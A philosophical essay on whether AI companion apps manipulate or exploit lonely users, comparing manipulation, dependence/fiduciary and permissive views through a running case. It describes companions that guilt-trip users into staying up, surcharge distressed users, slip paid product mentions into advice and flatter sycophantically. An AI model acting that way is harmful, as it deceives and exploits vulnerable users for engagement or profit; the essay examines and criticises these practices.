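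Susser and colleagues answer that open guilt trips aren't manipulation. A target who can't resist has been coerced, and one who can resist but doesn't has merely acted on bad reasons. In the shorter paper, they add that people who openly guilt-trip others have usually tried to hide what they are doing and failed.

This seems too neat. People can resist a lot of pressure that still makes it harder for them to do what they think best, and it would be odd to blame only their reasoning for that. Namvarpour and colleagues found guilt and obligation among users who appeared to be teenagers and who knew that their companions were artificial. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that someone who thinks manipulation must be hidden could distinguish two kinds of awareness. A user may know in a detached way that an app is manipulating her but lose sight of it while she is absorbed in the conversation. That may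 be true, but it uses the word "hidden" very broadly.

A better reply is that the manipulator's intention must be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield thinks it is enough that they could plausibly deny their real intentions. Neither version fits the nagging daughter, because her intention is obvious.

Both fit a company much better. When an AI companion tells a user that it will be hurt if she leaves, she can see that the sentence might keep her there, but she can't see how the system arrived at it. The system may have learned that this line works on lonely people, or on her in particular. The sentence also sounds as if the companion needs her, while the company's interest is in how long she stays.

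Telling her about the profiling might not be enough. Susser and colleagues think that a user would have to understand who is manipulating her, how and why, and whether warnings can achieve this is an empirical question. If she understood all of this and still stayed up out of guilt, Susser and colleagues would have to say that nobody had manipulated her. On Noggle's account, the company would still have manipulated her, because her guilt would be just as misplaced. Hiddenness therefore explains what is wrong with secret profiling, but manipulation doesn't always have to be hidden.

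### Emotions that fit and emotions that don't

Appeals to emotion are a normal part of moral conversation and are not always manipulative. Parents ask a child how she would feel if somebody took her toys. Pictures of diseased lungs frighten smokers who already know the statistics. Anger is often a reasonable response to injustice, and someone who felt nothing on learning of a serious injustice would not fully appreciate what was wrong.

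Noggle's idea of a fitting emotion helps sort these cases. An emotion can be wrong in kind, like joy at an injustice, or wrong in degree, like lasting fury over a small slight after the offender has apologised. Fear of lung cancer is fitting for a smoker, so the pictures help her see her situation as it is.

An emotion can also fit what a person sees and still mislead her. Wildman, Rietdijk and Archer discuss an example in their chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk. For a week in January 2012, Facebook researchers altered the feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer themselves, and the same was true of negative posts. The researchers took this as a sign that the users' moods had changed. A user's gloom may have fit the posts she saw, but it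 didn't fit her friends' actual news, because Facebook had hidden some of their positive posts. An AI companion that remembers months of conversations could have the same effect by reminding a user only of the friends who forgot her birthday, and never of those who called.

Timing is harder to judge, because a company can wait for the right moment to make an offer without changing anyone's emotions. A woman who is alone after a bad day has good reason to feel lonely. But even a justified emotion can take up too much of her attention, and she may then decide whether to buy a month's subscription based on how she feels that evening. Noggle counts giving an emotion too much attention as a failing too.

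On the other hand, loneliness is a real reason to want company, and a café doesn't manipulate anyone by selling soup on a cold day. How closely the product matches the mood seems to matter, so selling a lonely user a single call tonight is easier to defend than selling them a long subscription.

Susser and colleagues are stricter about timing. They would condemn a psychiatrist who advertised to people he suspected of being depressed, and only at the hours when they felt worst. The case is difficult because depressed people have reason to see a psychiatrist, and may be most willing to admit it at a bad moment. On Noggle's account, the advert is manipulative only if it exploits some distortion, for instance if despair stops people from comparing prices. The secrecy of the targeting also seems less serious if the advert only gives people a phone number, which they can think about calling in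 the morning.

Noggle argues that being unable to avoid influencing people doesn't justify every way of influencing them. A man on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Noggle uses this example against a defence of nudges, which are small changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices. The argument could also answer a company that sells an AI companion. The company might say nobody can blame it for how the companion replies to "goodnight", because any reply would affect the user's feelings.

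### When manipulation and exploitation come apart

Susser and colleagues' theory of manipulation needs a further condition to become a theory of exploitation, which is that the manipulator gains from what he does. The friends who kept the martini drinker sober gained nothing, so they manipulated him without exploiting him. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision doesn't exploit her either, and may be doing the right thing, although it would be better to find another way.

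A company can also exploit a user without manipulating her. Suppose it tells her that the subscription costs fifteen dollars for people who seem upset and ten for everyone else, and that she seems upset. She doesn't want to start again with another companion, so she pays. The company has hidden nothing, and she may be right that the calls are worth fifteen dollars to her. The price is still wrong on the unfair-exchange view, but the manipulation view gives little reason to object to it. Someone who thinks manipulation is a form of pressure could call the offer manipulative, but would then have to say the same of almost any hard bargain.

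In some intermediate cases, a company gains by distorting a user's choice but charges her a fair price. Defenders of the unfair-exchange view could say that the company manipulated her but did not exploit her, and this is partly a dispute about words. But the distinction affects what the company owes her. If it overcharged her, it can refund the difference, but if it sold her something at a fair price that she would never have bought in a calmer mood, she needs a way to undo the whole purchase.

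### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein argues that people should have a legal right not to be manipulated. He had earlier called an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues objected that deciding what is sufficient requires a value judgement. Sunstein now doubts that a precise definition is possible, but thinks the law can use an approximate one that covers the forms of manipulation governments should regulate.

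The Next Big Idea Club, which publishes short summaries of books, gives his main points in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice* and *You're Being Manipulated*. Manipulation is trickery that prevents people from deliberating, for instance by stirring up their emotions or burying important terms in small print. Societies already protect people against fraud and deception, and Sunstein wants to add protection against manipulation. (The EU's AI Act does already ban some manipulative uses of AI.)

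Sunstein applies the right to artificial intelligence, deepfakes and social pressure, among other things. He also applies it to "sludge", his word for needless obstacles, as when a company makes it easy to subscribe and hard to cancel. Sludge is hardly hidden from the people who face it, so his right would reach further than Susser and colleagues' definition, which covers only hidden influence. It would plausibly cover a companion app that sells subscriptions with one tap but accepts cancellations only by telephone during office hours.

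Sophie Gibert's work suggests that such a right may be unnecessary. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it infringes some other right the person already has, never merely because it is manipulation. This is plausible for a secret surcharge, since customers arguably have a right to honest prices. It is less plausible for a guilt trip at bedtime, because it's hard to name an existing right that the guilt trip infringes. If the guilt trip is still wrong, that supports something like Sunstein's proposal.

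However, a broad right could easily cover too much. Cohen points out that people routinely use mild manipulation to put each other at ease, and few people would want courts to hear such cases. Limiting the right to dealings between businesses and their customers would exclude most of them.

### How the company got her agreement

On this view, the companion in the running case that comforts the woman and lets her go (a) does nothing wrong. It influences her feelings openly, and it is reasonable to feel better after kind words. But if it told her that everyone at work adored her, she would be taking comfort in something that might well be false.

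The manipulation view differs most from the unfair-exchange view on the offer of voice calls at the usual ten dollars (b). If the company shows the offer to every free user after thirty conversations, it hasn't manipulated her. If the system chose tonight because it estimated that she would find it hard to say no, Susser and colleagues would object at any price. Noggle's answer depends on whether her loneliness makes a month of calls look better than it is. The company could find out by delaying the offer until the next morning. If hardly anyone subscribed then, it would know that the earlier sales had depended on users' mood.

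With the fifteen-dollar offer (c), she assumes that everyone pays the same, and the company profits from her mistake. This is wrong on both views, but for different reasons.

The companion that says it will be hurt if she leaves (d) is the clearest case. Nothing suggests that an app suffers when its user goes to bed, and even a human friend who took offence at an ordinary goodnight would be asking too much, so her guilt is misplaced. If she stays up although she thinks she ought to sleep, she also acts against her own judgement, and the company gains an hour of use from her lost sleep. Susser and colleagues would ask whether anybody intended this, whereas Michael Klenk thinks that carelessness about how an influence works can be enough to make it manipulation.

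A stranger who had installed the app ten minutes earlier could dismiss this remark from the companion far more easily than a woman who has confided in it for months. The manipulation view nevertheless implies much the same judgment of the remark in both cases.

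## Exploitation as abuse of dependence and trust

An old man lives alone, and on most days he sees only the carer who visits in the morning. One day she mentions, truthfully, that she can't pay her rent, and he gives her £500. She hasn't tricked him or overcharged him for anything. Still, many care agencies forbid staff to take money from clients, because a man who can't manage without his carer will find it hard to refuse her. He could simply walk away from a stranger who told him the same story.

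The dependence view explains why the carer's case is different. On this view, a company exploits a user when it uses her need for it or trust in it for its own gain instead of protecting her. How wrong it is for an AI companion to say it will be hurt if a user leaves therefore depends partly on how long she has confided in it.

### What the stronger party owes

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in the 1980s that people have a special duty to protect anyone who is particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices. Parents owe more to their own child than to the child next door because their own child will go hungry if they do nothing. The duty doesn't depend on a promise or a contract.

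According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodin thought that exploitation violates this duty, and he defined exploitation as "playing for advantage in situations where it is inappropriate to do so". A man may bluff his wife at poker, but not when she asks him whether she should see a doctor about a lump. Goodin thought it wrong to play for advantage against people who have stopped playing for advantage themselves, as friends do, or who are no match for the other side. A woman telling an AI companion about her day is not playing for advantage, and she is no match for the system.

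Goodin holds that the duty to vulnerable people is the same whatever made them vulnerable. Critics reply that this encourages people to take foolish risks, since others must always treat them gently afterwards. One compromise is that a rescuer may profit, within limits, from trouble that someone brought on herself. The worry about recklessness has little force for AI companions, because hardly anybody becomes lonely in order to be treated more gently.

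Allen Wood argued in 1995 that exploitation is wrong because it is disrespectful. He defined exploiting someone as using her vulnerability for one's own ends, and held that this degrades her even if she agrees to it and ends up better off. His definition does not require unfairness, so a company could exploit a user while charging her very little.

Ruth Sample also starts from respect, but she is more specific about how people fail to show it. They may neglect what another person needs for her wellbeing, take advantage of an injustice she has suffered, or buy and sell something that shouldn't be for sale. Companionship is plausibly one such thing. Sample later accepted that such a sale is exploitative only if the buyer or seller is already vulnerable. On Sample's account, then, a bored but popular student who pays for an AI companion probably isn't being exploited.

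Nicholas Vrousalis thinks exploitation is a form of domination. One person dominates another when he gets her to treat his power over her as a reason to do what he wants, and he exploits her when he does this to enrich himself. Suppose the only employer in a village asks one of his workers to paint his house on Sunday. He makes no threat, but she agrees because he controls her job. Vrousalis could call this exploitation even if the employer pays the normal rate for painting.

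### Whether exploitation has to be unfair

Wood and Vrousalis disagree with the unfair-exchange view mainly in denying that exploitation must involve unfairness. Richard Arneson objects that using someone's weakness for profit is often harmless, as when a man sells a sandwich to a hungry woman. Unless something about the deal is unfair, it is hard to see what the seller has done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia agrees with Arneson.

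Vrousalis could answer that a seller with competitors has no real power over his customer. But a seller who runs the only buffet on a long train journey does have some power over his customer, and he still seems to do nothing wrong if he charges the normal price.

The price is much less informative when one person relies on another's advice. A therapist might keep seeing a patient for a year after he has recovered because she has a gap in her timetable. Even if she charges her usual fee and he enjoys the sessions, she has taken advantage of him, since he was relying on her to say when to stop. This is unfair because of what she owed him as his therapist, and comparing her fees with other therapists' fees wouldn't reveal the unfairness.

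So Arneson is probably right that exploitation is always unfair in some sense. Defenders of the dependence view can accept this and add that what is fair between two people depends partly on what one has led the other to rely on.

### Trusting a fake friend

People who talk to a chatbot for long enough often start to trust it as they would a friend. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025), a paper on advertising in conversational search, introduced the term "fake friend dilemma" for the risk that a conversational agent will use this trust for some other purpose. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extends the idea to any AI agent that seems supportive while pursuing goals that conflict with the user's. The harms it lists include covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

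Suppose a woman asks her AI companion how to sleep better, and it recommends a brand of tablets whose maker has paid for the mention. The tablets may work and cost no more than others. But she would have been wary of the same recommendation in a banner ad, and she wasn't wary here because it came from something she confides in. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, points out that a caring therapist and a skilled con artist draw on the same understanding of people. So we can't judge whether a system is exploiting its user by how well it knows her.

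Most sceptics deny that an AI companion could be a real friend, because software doesn't care about anyone. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, agree, but they mainly argue that a person can't be a friend to a chatbot. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, which only makes sense if the other has a good of its own. A camel does, since food and water keep it healthy whatever anybody wants from it. Lott and Hasselberger think a chatbot is more like a car, whose "good condition" just means that it serves the purposes people have for it.

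Lott and Hasselberger use an imaginary chatbot, Lamentbot, to answer the objection that users love the character and have no interest in the software. Lamentbot plays a miserable person so that therapists can practise. If it cheered up, its makers would treat this as a fault and fix it, because even the character's happiness matters only as a feature of the product.

Helton (2026) argues similarly in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend* that a user can't act for a chatbot's sake if it has no interests of its own. When a reader asked how she could be sure that language models have no desires, she answered that desires probably require feelings and sensations, which she thinks no such model has. Philosophers disagree about this. Even if a companion did have interests, the company would still have its duties to the user, and it would also have to treat the companion properly.

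A chatbot can fail to be a friend without exploiting anyone. A novel isn't a friend either, but it can comfort a lonely reader. Lott and Hasselberger themselves describe a heartless vet who gives animals excellent care purely for the money. He isn't their friend, but they do well as long as good care pays. The danger is that he would keep a dog slightly ill if that paid better.

Friendship matters here mainly because of what people do for their friends. Someone who gives up an hour's sleep to sit with a sad friend helps that friend. If she gives up the same hour for an AI companion, the company behind it gets another hour of use, but on Lott and Hasselberger's account nobody receives her kindness.

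### Needs that the company helps to create

Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that AI companions can harm the lonely people who depend on them. Their term adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's name for an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. In cruel companionship, a user hopes for closeness and gets an imitation that may leave her more isolated and more reliant on the app, while developers can "profit from prolonging the very loneliness problem they claim to solve".

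Muldoon and Parke describe three ways this can happen. Constant affirmation makes the app a user's main way of managing her feelings. The relationship is also one-sided, because only the user can be hurt and only the developer can change the terms. Finally, easy conversation with the app may replace harder conversations with people, so she gets out of practice.

Their argument is mostly theoretical, and they say it doesn't describe every user. They also cite research in which companions relieved loneliness, so how often the cruel version occurs is an empirical question. But they give examples of how companies find and encourage the need. Luka aimed advertisements for Replika at lonely men and at people who had experienced childhood trauma. Some users of companion apps received an unrequested voice message that they had to pay to hear, with the text "Feels a bit intimate sending you a voice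 message for the first time".

A company's business model affects how much it gains from a user's dependence. Muldoon and Parke quote an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At those average rates, an extra hour every night for a year would bring in about $11 now and $55 with advertising. A company that sells only flat monthly subscriptions gains nothing directly from the extra hour, but it still gains if the user feels unable to cancel.

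Charging people to meet a need seems worse when the seller created it. A garage owner who scatters nails on the road and then repairs punctures at the normal price is clearly worse than an honest competitor who waits beside a bad road. The non-worseness claim holds that a deal which benefits both sides can't be worse than no deal. It doesn't help the garage owner, because the driver would have had no puncture without him and so is no better off for dealing with him. A company that charges an already lonely man for comfort can at least say that he would have been lonely without it. If its product has made him lonelier, it can't say this about the loneliness it caused.

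The comparison with nails is too harsh for most companion apps, though. They usually respond to a need users already had, and users come to rely on them partly because they help. A good physiotherapist also makes patients want to come back. Reliance is more suspicious when a company encourages it beyond what is useful to the user. One test is what the company would do with a feature that helped lonely users make friends and then cancel their subscriptions. If it tested such a feature and dropped it because people left, it would be prolonging their need on purpose.

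Exploiting a need the user already had can be worse than exploiting one the company created. Selling false hope to a trauma survivor, for example, is more serious than making a contented student slightly too fond of an app. But creating the need changes what the company owes the user. A garage owner owes a driver with a puncture a fair price, but if he scattered the nails that caused it, he owes a free repair. Similarly, a company that has deliberately made a user dependent ought to help her become less so, even if it loses her as a customer.

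### Doctors, therapists and trustees

The law has long dealt with people who must trust someone they can't check on. A patient usually can't tell whether she needs an operation, and a child can't tell whether his trustee is investing his inheritance wisely. Lawyers call the trusted party a fiduciary, from the Latin word for trust. As *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains, fiduciaries include doctors, lawyers and investment advisers, and their duty of loyalty forbids them to profit at the other person's expense without her consent. (Contract law has a related doctrine of undue influence.)

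A duty of loyalty is stricter than a duty not to cause harm. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary can't rely on a judgement that the trustee's own interest may have affected. Courts can make a disloyal trustee hand over her profit even when the beneficiary lost nothing. The care agency's ban on gifts similarly covers harmless gifts as well as harmful ones.

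Therapists are the closest comparison to AI companions, because therapy itself can make a patient attached to the therapist. The profession accepts some attachment but forbids therapists to use it for sex or money, and expects them to end treatment when the patient no longer needs it.

Several scholars have proposed extending such duties to technology companies. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online services holding personal information should be "information fiduciaries", and *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) applies his idea to generative AI companies. Aguirre and colleagues, in *AI loyalty* (2020), took doctors, therapists and lawyers as models for AI assistants. They hoped people would share more with a loyal assistant, which could then serve them better. A disloyal assistant could use the same disclosures against them. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall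 and Shekman described how to build systems for operators who already have fiduciary duties.

Lange's version is the most useful for AI companions because it explains how a company could acquire fiduciary duties without explicitly agreeing to them. The company must have power over someone who relies on it and must also have undertaken to act in that person's interest. Power alone isn't enough, since employers have it over staff who rely on them and aren't fiduciaries. Lange argues that a company can make this undertaking by designing a system that shows concern for the user and invites her to rely on it. Replika's slogan is "the AI companion who cares", and a clause in the terms of service denying that anyone cares would not cancel the invitation.

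Such a company would owe its users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of candour would bar the company from having a companion promise to be there forever when the service may close next year. The duty of care would require it to look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. The duty of loyalty would still allow it to make a profit, but not to let its interest in keeping users online shape the companion's behaviour at their expense.

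According to Lange, a company must remove a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must stop the conflict from affecting its decisions, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who design the companion's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity. Lange thinks AI companies are in a harder position than financial advisers, because an adviser's commission is separate from the advice, while training a system to increase engagement builds the conflict into the product.

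This contrast seems a little overdrawn, since an adviser on commission can also slip into recommending whatever pays. But she can notice the temptation and resist it, and her client can ask how she earns her money. A user who asks an AI companion which of its habits came from engagement figures can't expect a reliable answer.

The best-known critics of Balkin's proposal are Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argued in 2019 that a duty of loyalty can't resolve the deep conflict between users and a company that profits from their attention. They also noted that directors owe duties to shareholders, and warned that a reassuring legal label might make stronger reforms seem unnecessary. Lange replies by limiting the proposal to AI systems that people use over long periods and presenting it as an addition to regulation. This addresses the concern about scope better than the conflict of interest, because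 a company whose revenue depends on how long people use its product might have to change how it earns money to be loyal to them.

To find harms that users can't see, a company has to watch those users more closely, and Lange admits that this increases its power over them. Requiring good faith can also hinder reform. Lange discusses a developer who makes an assistant push back more often, sincerely believing that this is better for users and expecting to lose business. In Lange's view, the developer acts wrongly if users never authorised the change, even if it was announced in advance. That seems too strict when a company is trying to undo dependence that it caused, because the most dependent users may be the least willing to agree. Lange does allow changes that the law requires, and suggests offering users a choice where possible.

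A narrower duty, not to use people's confidences to sell them things or keep them online, would avoid some of these problems. It would cover much of what is objectionable without requiring the company to decide what a good life is for each user.

### Bakers and best friends

The dependence view objects to businesses that keep a need going, or that use a customer's trust to sell her what she wouldn't otherwise want. A dentist who drills healthy teeth does both. The view doesn't object to profiting from needs in itself, which every business does. A baker needs hungry customers, but they don't rely on him to tell them when they have eaten enough, and eating ends their hunger.

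A company can have an incentive to exploit its users, however, without doing so. Physiotherapists would earn more if their patients never recovered, but most still try to help them recover. Muldoon and Parke show convincingly that companion companies can gain from loneliness, but showing that a particular company exploits its users also requires evidence that it has acted on this incentive.

A better objection is that human friends also depend on each other. They feel hurt when a friend leaves early, and sometimes say so. If this is acceptable between people, why is it exploitation when an AI companion does it?

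Part of the answer is that friends can usually hurt each other, so both have reason to be careful. They also care about each other, as Lott and Hasselberger stress, so a friend who sees that you are exhausted will normally want you to go to bed even if she would like you to stay. When she says she is hurt, it is usually true. Plenty of friendships fall short of this. A man who discourages his friend from seeing anyone else because he likes being needed is exploiting her by the standard that applies to companies, though in both cases the dependence itself is harmless until someone uses it.

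### What the months of confiding change

On this view, the clearest wrong in the running case is (d), the companion's claim that it will be hurt. The woman has come to care about the companion over several months, and the company uses that care to keep her awake. A user who hears the same line on her first evening has little attachment for the company to abuse, so the remark is better described as manipulation, or as an early attempt to create an attachment.

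The fifteen-dollar offer (c) is a betrayal as well as an overcharge. The user told the companion about her bad day because she had nobody else to tell, and the company used what she said to raise her price. A shop that guessed her mood from the hour she was browsing and added the same five dollars would also overcharge her, but it wouldn't break a confidence. The betrayal would still be wrong if the surcharge were ten cents, just as a trustee may not take even ten pounds from the trust. Vrousalis's account also covers the openly announced surcharge that was a problem for the manipulation view, since the company's power over her makes her pay it.

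A loyal companion would comfort her tonight and let her go (a). Over time, the company may owe her more. If she has mentioned no other person for months, a friend or therapist would eventually ask why, and a companion that never asks may be keeping her from other people.

This view's verdict is least certain for the offer of voice calls at the usual ten dollars (b). Lange would allow the company to make a profit, and the calls may be good for the user. But a therapist who waited until a patient was crying to propose a package of extra sessions would be misusing her position, even at her normal rate. Much depends on whether the companion itself makes the offer, in reply to what the user has just confided. If the company put the same offer on its subscription page, she could look at it in the morning and decide without having to turn down the companion she talks to every night.

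## The case that most personalised influence is legitimate

A hotel receptionist who sees that a guest has been crying might speak more gently and find her a quieter room. The guest will probably come back and the hotel will profit, but nobody would say it had exploited her. The permissive view holds that most personalised influence by AI systems is like this. On this view, a company that responds to a user's feelings usually gives her something she wants, and it does wrong only in a few recognisable ways, such as lying to her.

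### Care, choice and ordinary trade

People who look after others need to notice how they feel. A nurse, for example, does her job better if she speaks differently to a terrified patient than to a bored one. An AI companion that couldn't recognise distress might answer news of a death with a joke, and it couldn't direct a suicidal user to a crisis line. BACP's *The big issue*, an article for British counsellors, cites research in which people rated AI replies higher for empathic concern than replies from human therapists. In another study it cites, people felt more heard when they received messages written by AI than by humans. High ratings don't prove that the replies did anyone lasting good, but feeling heard is a large part of what people want from a companion.

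Defenders also argue that adults should be free to choose comfort from a machine. In July 2026, several large Chinese technology companies closed their companion services to comply with new rules on emotional dependence. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, as saying, "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents."

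Her comparison captures the anti-paternalist argument well. A widow may spend every evening with her dog, and it would be rude to tell her the pet-food company is using her. Telling a woman that her AI companion exploits her can be condescending in the same way, because it suggests she doesn't understand her own life. People who restrict a product for its users' good may also have other motives. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the same reporter she suspected the Chinese rules were partly meant to make women have more children.

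However, calling someone exploited needn't insult them. Locke's captain was sensible to buy the overpriced anchor, and the criticism is of the seller. The anti-paternalist argument is therefore much stronger against taking AI companions away from adults than against rules on how companies may treat users. If a government banned companies from charging distressed users more, a lonely woman could still talk to her companion all night.

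According to the permissive view, charging for companionship is also ordinary trade. Scientific American reports that companion apps tend to charge $10 to $20 a month for extra features, and that Replika users must pay to call their companion a partner or spouse. Florists and wedding photographers also charge for romance, even if putting marriage behind a paywall sounds grotesque. Fewer companies would try to relieve loneliness if they couldn't earn money from it.

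### What critics got wrong about advertising

Philosophers had a similar argument about advertising long before chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. Galbraith thought businesses create the desires they then satisfy. If so, a company can't defend itself by saying it gives people what they want.

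Friedrich Hayek replied that people also get their desires for music, art and knowledge from their culture. If only desires that arose without outside influence counted as a person's own, few would count beyond the desires for food, shelter and sex.

Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), built on this reply. He borrowed Harry Frankfurt's idea that a desire is truly mine if I want to have it. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal isn't his own in this sense if he wishes he didn't have it. Arrington disowned his desire for a steak sauce whose advert he hated, but he thought that people fully accept most of the desires they pick up from advertising. His best evidence was that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse".

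Another complaint about adverts is that they sell fantasies. One of Arrington's examples is an advert for lipstick and nail colour that promised an "adventure in paradise". He answers that people often pay for a feeling, and that the feeling can be real even if the advert describes a fantasy. Customers who don't get the feeling will stop buying. This argument fits AI companions even better than cosmetics, since the feeling of company is most of what the user pays for.

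Arrington also denied that advertisers control people. On his definition, you control someone's action only if you intend to bring about every condition for it that isn't already in place. A brainwasher tries to do this, but a teacher or an advertiser relies on interests that people already have. This definition is too narrow. In reply to Arrington, Crisp's *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* imagines an evil genius who uses mind control to make someone dance a jig. The genius has plainly controlled his victim, even if the trick relies on a desire the victim already had. So a company can't show that it left a lonely user free merely by pointing out that she wanted companionship before she found the app.

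In *Ethics and manipulation in advertising*, Phillips (1997) reviewed a large body of research and concluded that advertising has only a modest effect on how much people consume and which brands they choose. If critics have greatly overestimated advertising's power, most of their moral case against it fails.

But Phillips accepted that manipulative advertising would probably be unethical if it worked as well as the critics say. His defence therefore depends on how well advertising worked in his time, when a magazine advert couldn't be adapted to what its reader had said the week before. Whether AI systems influence people more strongly than those adverts did is an empirical question that research on television and print can't settle.

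An influence that is weak on average can still be strong for a few people. Arrington admitted that advertising might harm "a few poor souls", and said he didn't know whether that was enough reason to regulate it. This harm matters more with a product for lonely people, because it may attract many of the customers who are easiest to harm.

### Safeguards instead of bans

Ambrose (2026) makes the fullest recent policy case against broad restrictions in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. US states had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots by August 2026, and Ambrose thinks many repeat mistakes legislators made with social media. The report is about children, but several of its arguments also apply to adults.

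Ambrose objects to comparing chatbots with cigarettes because every brand of cigarette contains the same dangerous chemicals, whereas chatbots differ a great deal. The report also argues that research doesn't support calling chatbot use an addiction. A ban would remove help available at any hour, in a country where shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million people. Ambrose is wary of the duties of loyalty that defenders of the dependence view favour, because companies that fear lawsuits over a vague duty may block useful conversations about suicide or eating disorders.

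This is a serious objection to vague duties, though a narrow rule against using what people confide to sell them things would largely avoid it. The report's defence of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the cost of accuracy, is weaker. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* which found that users prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice, and concludes that people enjoy affirming language. But the same finding shows that people can like a chatbot that serves them badly.

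Others argue that restrictions could take help away from people who have few alternatives. Reason's *Lawmakers Want to Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* (2025) warned that they could cut off "a mental health lifeline". TechRadar asked a therapist whether other countries should follow China, and the title of its article quotes the therapist: *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful*. Song said AI gave her the patient company she needed when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek this kind of comfort.

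Isolated people may also be the ones companions harm most. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) quotes Zhang Qiyang, first author of a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, warning that companions could leave "those who most need human support the most exposed to harm". A companion could both relieve someone's loneliness tonight and make it harder for her to find friends over the next year. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) mentions both evidence of short-term relief and reports of dependence. So isolated people's use of companions doesn't by itself show that restrictions would hurt them.

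Shutting a service overnight takes something from people who have come to rely on it, which is a reason against doing so. Chen Yu, a doctoral student who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone in *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) that she would prefer better regulation to bans. She thinks platforms that close a service should let users save their memories and move their characters elsewhere.

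### Where defenders draw the line

Almost everyone who holds the permissive view accepts some limits on what companies may do. They trust users to judge what is good for themselves, so they have reason to object when a company prevents users from making that judgment or takes advantage of people who can't make it.

Deception is the clearest exception. Arrington said explicitly that he was defending advertising against the charge of control and leaving deception aside. Ambrose wants companies to disclose when someone has paid for content in a chatbot's replies, as search engines do with adverts, and supports standards to deal with chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. Ambrose also backs laws that make companies refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, a safeguard that itself requires companies to infer how users feel.

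Children are another exception. *Ethics of Business Ads Directed at Children* argues that advertising needn't be manipulative but that advertising to children always is, because they can't yet make free and informed decisions about what to buy. Ambrose is less strict and opposes a ban on targeted advertising, but criticises rewards that exploit children's inability to see that a company is manipulating them. The report's examples of bad design include a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when the user doesn't log in every day. Ambrose would mostly leave such features to parental controls, but these don't protect adults who live alone.

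Companies also mustn't make it hard to leave. Arrington's argument depends on this condition, because he relies on disappointed customers to go elsewhere. If a company hides the cancel button for a subscription, renewals no longer show that its customers are happy.

### Consent on a bad night

When a woman with toothache agrees to a filling, nobody thinks her pain makes her consent invalid. If it did, dentists couldn't treat the people who need them most. Defenders of the permissive view can make the same argument about a lonely user who pays for company. Her distress gives her a reason to buy, and it is hard to see how refusing to deal with her until she felt better would respect her.

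But distress can also stop someone from thinking about her reasons. Under Arrington's test, a person acts from compulsion if he knows of a good reason not to act and acts anyway. Arrington says he would be a victim of compulsion if he bought a Mazda sports car knowing that his family would go hungry. This test doesn't work well for a distressed user. It would count much ordinary weakness of will as compulsion, and it would miss someone who was too upset to remember that her rent was due.

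The size of the commitment should matter too. A company can reasonably take a distressed person's word when she buys something cheap that she can return, but it has much less reason to rely on her word if she signs up for a year and can't get her money back.

Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, offers a better test, which asks whether the person would accept the way she came to want something. He takes it from the philosopher John Christman, who sets three conditions for a desire to be autonomous:

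1. The person didn't resist the process that produced the desire when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had.
2. Her lack of resistance doesn't result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Aylsworth uses the test to defend some manipulation. In one of his examples, Samantha asks a hypnotist to help her stop smoking, and the hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear. She wanted to stop and didn't mind how, so the hypnotist hasn't undermined her autonomy. In another, the social media sites where Maya gets her news play on her unconscious fears until she buys things she doesn't need. She would object if she learned what had happened.

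This version of the permissive view is more demanding than Arrington's. Aylsworth thinks most of today's manipulative advertising is still wrong on this view, because few people would accept someone else's profit as a good reason to plant desires in them. A company may profit, but its methods must also serve an end the user has chosen for herself.

A company could actually apply the test by telling a distressed user, the day after she subscribed, that it had timed the offer to her mood, and asking whether she wanted to keep the subscription or get a refund. Some users would say that a bad evening was when they needed the offer, and others would feel used. The company would need an explicit answer, because people often keep paying for things they have forgotten about.

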